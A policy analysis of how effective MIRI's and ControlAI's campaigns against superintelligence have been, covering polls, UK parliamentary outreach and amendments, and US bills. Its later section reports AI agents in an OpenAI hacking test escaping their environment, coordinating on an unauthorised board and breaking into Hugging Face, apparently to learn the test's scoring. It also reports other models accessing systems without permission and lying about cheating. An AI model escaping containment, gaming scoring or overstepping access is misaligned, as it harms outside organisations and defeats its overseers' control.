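Other organisations were publicising the same danger, which makes it harder to credit any change in opinion to MIRI or ControlAI. On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released its Statement on Superintelligence, the open letter that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures had signed, including Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am.

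The petition's demand was close to ControlAI's, and Bannon had also endorsed MIRI's book. But FLI ran the petition, so neither campaign can count the signatures among its own results.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about slowing, pausing or stopping AI in several different ways:

- May 2025: the Axios Harris 100 Poll asked whether businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast despite the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% chose getting it right and 23% chose speed.
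- October 2025: Future of Life Institute (2025) published its own survey of American adults. In it 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- March 2026: Ipsos found that 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes the result.
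- May 2026: YouGov, polling for *The Economist*, found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- June 2026: the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on competing approaches to overseeing advanced AI. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most supported measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or no restrictions.
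- September 2026: YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted development to slow down but very few wanted it stopped completely.
- October 2026: the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The figures appear in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

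Most Americans clearly want AI to develop more slowly, but it is less clear that they want a ban. In FLI's survey, 64% supported a pause that would end once somebody proved AI safe, which sounds reasonable to almost anyone who doesn't expect the proof to take decades. FLI also found 73% support for letting development continue slowly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both a pause and continued development. These respondents probably wanted more caution and had no firm view about how to get it.

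When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a middle option, most chose it, which fits ControlAI's licensing proposal better than MIRI's halt. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* similarly reports that about three-quarters of adults wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before release. But MIRI's halt would leave existing AI in use, so someone who told CBS they didn't want AI "stopped completely" might still accept it.

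Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, the danger MIRI and ControlAI describe. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and they hoped for medical breakthroughs. Many people who share the campaigners' fears would therefore object to an American halt that left China free to continue. Both organisations want China included, but voters can't tell that from a question about stopping AI.

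Agreement with a proposal is also weak evidence that voters care enough to punish a politician who opposes it. The AP-NORC poll comes closer to measuring importance. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. Respondents did not have to choose among these goals, so they could call all of them important.

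Public Citizen's memo includes a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. Even this result does not show that those voters would abandon their usual party over the issue. ControlAI's theory of change depends on superintelligence becoming one of the country's ten most salient issues, but none of these figures shows how voters rank it against prices, health care or immigration.

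Two pollsters each asked the same question before and after the book was published. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, though it remained higher than in 2023 and 2024. Opinion was turning against AI during the campaigns, but neither question was about extinction, and Bloomberg Government describes growing majorities who feared for jobs and education.

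No such comparison exists for the incidents of summer 2026, because no pollster in these results asked the same question before and after July. YouGov's 71% in May and AP-NORC's 64% in October are not directly comparable, since the two organisations used different samples and probably different answer options. The two figures give no reason to think that support for slowing AI down fell or rose sharply.

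### Whether hearing about extinction persuades people

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that MIRI and its more moderate critics each believe their own message is also better public relations. An experiment could settle part of this disagreement by giving some people a blunt warning and others a mild one.

The best available test of MIRI's own message is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed the argument with him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and responses from 89 of them could be matched across both surveys.

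The 89 respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of only one range. Only 35 respondents changed their answer, 29 of them upwards.

People who knew little about the subject moved most:

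| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before.

This is encouraging for MIRI, because it needs to persuade newcomers and none of the 15 who knew a little became less worried. The evidence is thin, though. Everyone had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. They answered again immediately afterwards, when some may have felt obliged to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. There was no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems and do not claim that the result would hold for other audiences. The two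 experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show that informed people find the case weak.

AI Impacts, a research group, tested written arguments on about 570 people and got a less encouraging result. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that people who read only the arguments raised their estimate of the risk by 1.3% on average. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate than raised it. Whether people answered by slider, button or text box also affected how much their estimates changed.

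The counterarguments matter because anyone who follows a public debate will hear them. Kestin also raised objections at Harvard, but Soares could answer each one in person there. A long interview may therefore persuade people better than a short clip or an advertisement, though this is a guess from two very different studies, neither of which compared a blunt message with a softer one. Before 2026, MIRI planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work. Those results would be more useful than another count of views.

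### New supporters or people who already agreed

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down well before the book was published. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the same poll, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That September, 63% of voters told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. FLI found almost the same support for a pause two years later.

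These surveys were taken before ControlAI began its present campaign and before MIRI promoted the book, so neither effort can have created the majorities that both now cite. Earlier campaigning had already reached the public, however. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement about extinction in May 2023, and Yudkowsky had been warning about it for years.

The campaigns may have strengthened people's views in ways that these poll questions don't measure. Someone who vaguely wanted slower AI in 2023 could have read the book, become convinced that superintelligence would kill their children, and still given a pollster the same answer. MIRI described some signs of this in December 2025, saying that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that strangers took the subject more seriously in conversation. MIRI also reports 195 new donors in that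 month's fundraiser, though some of them may have been old sympathisers.

In the discussion of that fundraiser, a reader asked how MIRI judged which projects had worked. A MIRI employee replied that the book was a "slam dunk" but gave no measurement. By autumn 2026, MIRI was announcing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It described this as happening in the wake of Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from inside the industry and the rogue AI incidents, and did not include the book in that list.

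On this evidence, the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured caution, and gave some of them a much more specific fear. It probably also persuaded some newcomers, as Soares did at Harvard, but nobody has shown that it persuaded enough of them to change national opinion. Even at Harvard, 93% of the audience already agreed before he spoke that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

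## How legislators responded to briefings and draft bills

ControlAI's effect on legislators is easier to measure than its effect on the public, because it asks each legislator to sign a statement and publishes the names. By spring 2026 it had far more signatures from British legislators than people in Parliament had told it to expect, but it has had much more trouble turning that support into law.

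### What the signatures count

ControlAI started with no contacts in the British parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by the pseudonymous lgonza, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the outreach, holding more than 160 meetings.

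Leticia García Martínez, who leads that work, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff. They all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and at times she believed them. The first ten or so signatures came slowly because early supporters took the biggest risk. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. This supports ControlAI's preference for public commitments.

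However, ControlAI has gained signatories more slowly since December 2025. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the total passed 100 in the second week of that month. ControlAI had gained seven or eight signatories a month until then, and gained about five a month from then until May. On 30 July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. ControlAI may have been too busy with amendments and a bill to collect as many signatures, or it may have already reached the most receptive politicians.

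The exact rate behind ControlAI's one-in-two claim is 48.5%. It covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before the meeting, and excludes anyone who signed by email or in person before the briefing began. This is a sensible measure of a briefing's effect because it does not count people who had already decided. Applied to 160 meetings, the rate gives about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 signatures probably came some other way.

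The rate also leaves out everyone who never agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it began by contacting all UK lawmakers, and there are roughly 1,400 MPs and peers at Westminster alone. Fewer than 7% of them had signed by May. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction risk are probably more open to the warning than those who don't, so ControlAI shouldn't expect half of the others to sign even if it could meet them all.

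Messages from constituents have produced few signatures directly. Between December 2024 and January 2026, people used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. British subscribers to its mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails by May, and lgonza and a co-author estimate that five to ten parliamentarians signed because of these emails alone. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails probably also help ControlAI get meetings, an effect this estimate leaves out.

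Even prominent supporters don't necessarily want what ControlAI wants. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign in Parliament by July. She told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. She also wanted global regulation but did not list a ban. A British government that invested heavily in AI might become more reluctant to restrict it.

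### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for their variety of methods, sizes and political circumstances. For each one they looked at how many people it recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group.

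| Campaign and launch year | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a short statement |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| The Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
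| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 | 3 years | Up to 2, informally | Signed open letters |
| Results UK, 1986 | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined cross-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
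| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Made a pledge as voters |

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, since it is also a small organisation asking individual parliamentarians for public support. It gained 246 supporters, or about 45 a year, compared with roughly 94 a year for ControlAI. This difference comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, and Zero Hour had 192 after five and a half years. Zero Hour may have recruited faster than its average at first, because the easiest people to persuade tend to sign early.

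The 16-month comparison also slightly overstates ControlAI's pace because it starts in December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September and the systematic ones to November. Counting from September would reduce the pace by about a fifth.

The People's Pledge signed up MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, but under much better conditions. A poll before its launch found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI had to explain its subject to most of the MPs it met. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI's most impressive achievement was building a cross-party group around an idea few politicians had encountered.

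lgonza and the co-author also claim that ControlAI did this with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Their own figures contradict this, because Zero Hour had fewer people working on Parliament and the People's Pledge had a smaller staff overall. They say ControlAI reached 8.9% of parliamentarians, compared with 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The 8.9% seems to count all 125 signatories but only the members of the two Westminster houses, without the devolved legislatures that 32 of the signatories belong to. Using Westminster for both would give 6.6%.

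Signatures also differ in what they commit people to. The comparison rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's, but Zero Hour asked MPs to support a particular bill and ControlAI's statement does not. ControlAI's request was still not trivial, because using the word "extinction" in public carries some risk to an MP's reputation.

The comparison isn't independent of ControlAI, which supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose these ties and invite criticism, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Their choice of comparisons did not obviously favour ControlAI, since they picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns.

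The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it led to the kind of law it campaigned for. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to win binding limits on Britain's carbon emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It was the first binding national climate law in any country, and the government had not waited for a climate disaster in Britain before announcing the bill.

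That should encourage ControlAI, but it also shows how much more support ControlAI still has to win. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem in 2005, and Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff. It got 64% of MPs to sign, about nine times as many as ControlAI had in May 2026. Signing a parliamentary motion is a weak commitment, so even weak commitments may be useful if enough MPs make them.

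### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI's supporters raised superintelligence in the House of Lords twice in January 2026. On 8 January, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how ministers would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity.

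Peers debated superintelligence again on the 29th, and one of the two debates was specifically about an international moratorium. One speaker quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic at length, including his concern that individuals could use AI to develop biological weapons (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Quoting the head of an AI company is a good way to persuade colleagues who might dismiss a campaigner. But Amodei kept building more powerful AI while warning about these dangers, so a listener could accept everything he said and still not support a moratorium.

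Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, said he remained optimistic about the technology but was increasingly alarmed by its direction. In his speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he mentioned a large cyber-espionage operation that used AI agents, which Anthropic had detected in September 2025. Peers were therefore responding to actual misuse of AI as well as to predictions. García Martínez says sexualised deepfakes also made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate. The support ControlAI won before summer 2026 came before the best-known incidents, but some harm from AI was already visible.

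Clement-Jones also welcomed another peer's suggestion that Britain follow "the Warnock approach". In 1984, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Britain license research on human embryos and forbid it beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament enacted both rules in 1990, which shows that it can restrict a new technology after a long public argument and without a disaster. But Parliament took six years to act, and no industry as rich as AI stood to lose from the restrictions. Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended this approach for AI eight years earlier and that the government had not followed it.

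### An emergency shutdown power

A debate does not change the law, so ControlAI next helped write an amendment. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a new clause, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from hacking. Eleven other MPs backed the clause: seven Labour members, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

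The clause, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed ministers to take power to shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
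- it was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. If a data centre's operator had broken the rules, the government could also close its premises or turn off its systems, but the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

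Operators would have to prepare by installing shutdown equipment, setting up a secure line to the government and holding regular exercises. This resembles a small, national version of the "off-switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024. People who think governments will act only after an incident could support it too, because it would give ministers something to use when one came.

The clause would have done little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It covered only AI that a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, could already use, so it might not have applied to a model that escaped during a company's private tests. Under its wording, ministers would also have had to wait until AI had compromised a network. Andrea Miotti nevertheless said, in a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, that the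 clause would help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. That definition appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly government report. It could have helped people drafting later laws, but it would not have restricted any developer.

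The Commons never voted on Sobel's clause. MPs debated it on 16 June along with many other proposed changes to the bill. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they voted on only three of these changes and rejected them all. The three concerned Britain's reliance on foreign technology, a register of hostile states, and sharing information with countries that lack fair trials. The closest vote was 162 to 246. The bill then passed the Commons without the clause.

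Twelve MPs, including Sobel, had backed the clause. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they made up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. MPs also did not vote on a much more modest proposal. It would have required officials to send the AI Security Institute technical information about cyber incidents involving AI within 72 hours, according to the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

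### What happened to the idea in the Lords

In a debate on 14 July, parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the UK cyber bill (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Two peers, Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services would cover chatbots and AI agents.

Clement-Jones then revived the shutdown power. He described it as a democratically accountable last resort for stopping a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. On 7 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that people in the industry welcomed the attempt to protect national security but also wanted British firms to depend less on foreign technology.

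The government rejected the idea later that week. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good reason not to rely on a British switch to protect against superintelligence built in California, but a weaker reason to have no switch for emergencies such as AI in a British data centre attacking British hospitals. ControlAI could also use the government's argument to support an international ban.

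On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help officials learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent similar ones. Ministers would settle further rules after consulting the industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

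These powers would help a future licensing regulator, which would need to examine companies' systems before deciding whether to approve them. But Telecompaper and Smith do not describe requiring developers to seek permission. ControlAI also can't take full credit for the government's change of approach, because it came after the summer's incidents. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko had proposed amendments on the AI Security Institute's legal powers, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links those amendments directly to the attack on Hugging Face.

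### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI wanted an MP to do what the amendment could not by introducing its draft bill as a private member's bill. These bills, which are brought by members who are not ministers, rarely become law unless the government supports them or at least allows them enough time in Parliament.

Sobel agreed to introduce a bill with ControlAI's support. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes a BBC report that the bill would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI" in Britain. No other G7 country had done this. Unlike NC12, the bill would impose the restriction before any emergency.

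When Sobel introduced the proposed ban in September, more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister to adopt it. If all of them had signed the earlier statement, more than half of its supporters were willing to go beyond a mild request and support a ban. That would be strong evidence for Gabriel Alfour's plan to lead legislators through increasingly difficult public actions. But some may have been new supporters, and the summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have persuaded many of them.

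The government had not met the statement's milder request. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. In December 2025 the department responsible told Friedman that AI was "already regulated in the UK". When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister pointed to existing regulators and the cyber security bill, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript published by Westminster Brief. By autumn the government still had not introduced the promised law and had rejected Sobel's ban.

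### Access to ministers

Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills the government introduces and largely control how much time Parliament has for other bills. AI companies concentrate on ministers. In the government's published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The department then responsible for AI had 314 industry meetings and none with ControlAI.

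These figures aren't directly comparable. The 530 meetings involved more than 50 organisations, an average of around ten each, while ControlAI is one organisation. Many of the meetings may have concerned investment, data centres or the use of AI in public services rather than limits on superintelligence. ControlAI also chose to focus on MPs and peers, whose meetings the government does not publish. The published records also omit informal conversations and meetings with ministers' political advisers, so both sides may have had more contact with the government than the figures show.

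The industry still had much better access. In the main AI department, industry meetings outnumbered those with everyone else by almost nine to one. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while all the organisations outside the industry had 28 between them. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that invest in Britain, and a meeting doesn't prove that a company got what it wanted. But a minister who met mostly with the industry would have heard much more about the drawbacks of restricting AI than about the case for it.

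ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before Andy Burnham took over in the summer of 2026. Burnham gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, and the department that had proposed the cyber security bill no longer exists. Some of the people ControlAI had persuaded may therefore no longer have been in a position to help. The change affected its supporters in Parliament less, which is one advantage of having many of them. But elections can reduce parliamentary support too. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

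### Canada, Germany and the United States

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it worked. In the first two months of the year, the number it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined rose from about 50 to more than 100, with one employee in each country. This shows that ControlAI can get meetings outside Britain, but it has not published a comparable conversion rate for Canada or Germany.

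Legislators have gone furthest in Canada, where one ControlAI staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti and a colleague from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger. Hearings put the argument on the public record and let members question it, though committees don't have to accept the witnesses' advice.

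ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign that asks directly for a prohibition on superintelligence. This will test its theory much better than the British statement did, because politicians who sign will have endorsed the policy ControlAI wants, and those who refuse can't be relying on the government's promise of milder regulation.

With little more than one full-time employee working on Congress, ControlAI had met 18 of its 535 voting members, or about 3%, and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026. Most of the meetings without a member present were with staff, who can brief the member they work for but cannot commit them to anything.

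The opposition is also better organised in the United States. García Martínez cites figures showing that Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, who also worked on matters such as tax and competition. Technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 elections, partly to defeat politicians they thought were holding AI back. Such spending might make a member of Congress hesitate even after a persuasive briefing, while a British MP who signs ControlAI's statement has little to fear from it.

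MIRI has relied more on its book and draft agreement than on collecting pledges, so its influence on legislators is harder to measure. Its evidence comes from private conversations, including remarks by members of Congress about the book. Without public commitments, voters and colleagues can't tell which politicians agree with MIRI, and can't hold them to that position when a bill comes up.

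## Whether the incidents of 2026 did what persuasion had not

By May 2026 ControlAI had met few members of Congress. That summer, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The dates only partly support the impression that the incident achieved in weeks what campaigners had failed to achieve in years.

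### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the delay at nearly two weeks, presumably counting from before the break-in.

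METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Though less sinister than trying to overpower people, this fits a worry MIRI and ControlAI share, that an AI could do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal in a way nobody intended.

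According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had accessed four other services. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Meta said that one of its models had hacked a company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. These disclosures made it hard to dismiss the July attack as one company's bad luck, but sceptics could still blame careless testing, which companies can fix without giving up on superintelligence.

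### The reaction in Congress

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on advanced AI. The table shows these and two more that followed in September, drawing mainly on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| Bill | Sponsors | First public step | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July | Developers must be able to suspend or shut down advanced AI |
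| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Introduced 23 July | Independent audits, and a power to suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Announced 3 September | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Announced 9 September | Federal guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents |

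The Frontier Act would create a new under secretary of commerce, who would license the auditors. Six members are unlikely to have agreed on all this in a week, so they had probably been working on it before the attack. The attack may have affected the bill's timing more than its contents.

Activity in Congress picked up again in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to ask about it. The same day, one House member proposed a special session of Congress on AI and another called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*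 reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders that month to speed up pending AI bills, because AI agents had escaped.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to develop AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the next day that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had only one more week of work before its members left to campaign for November's midterm elections.

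### What the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bills define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This definition covers more than AI that is substantially better than people at every cognitive task. It also includes AI that is slightly better than people at most things, and AI that has large gaps in its abilities but could still plan and carry out a catastrophe.

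Sanders and Casar's first definition was even broader. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal. The later wording makes that argument harder, but a regulator would still face the same measurement problem as under ControlAI's plan.

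The pause would cover any AI whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already public. People could keep using released models. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Taken literally, the rule against modification would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw.

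The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, which could take years. A president opposed to the law could shorten the pause by appointing people quickly and having them write weak rules, while one who wanted a long halt could leave posts empty.

Under the licensing system that would follow, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and would have to give the regulator full access to its systems, staff and facilities. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. The department could order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

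The bill would also ban AI with what Sanders and Casar call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists such abilities as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Casar says the bill would also forbid AI from building other AI. Some models already lie about cheating on tasks, so a strict regulator might find at least one forbidden characteristic in every leading system, and the bill would then restrict much more than superintelligence.

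Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for the government to destroy. Sanders says he modelled these penalties on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

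Both bills were still in committee in early November. The Senate version was in the Commerce Committee, led by the Republican Ted Cruz, who hoped to advance a different AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs if it did not pass by early January 2027.

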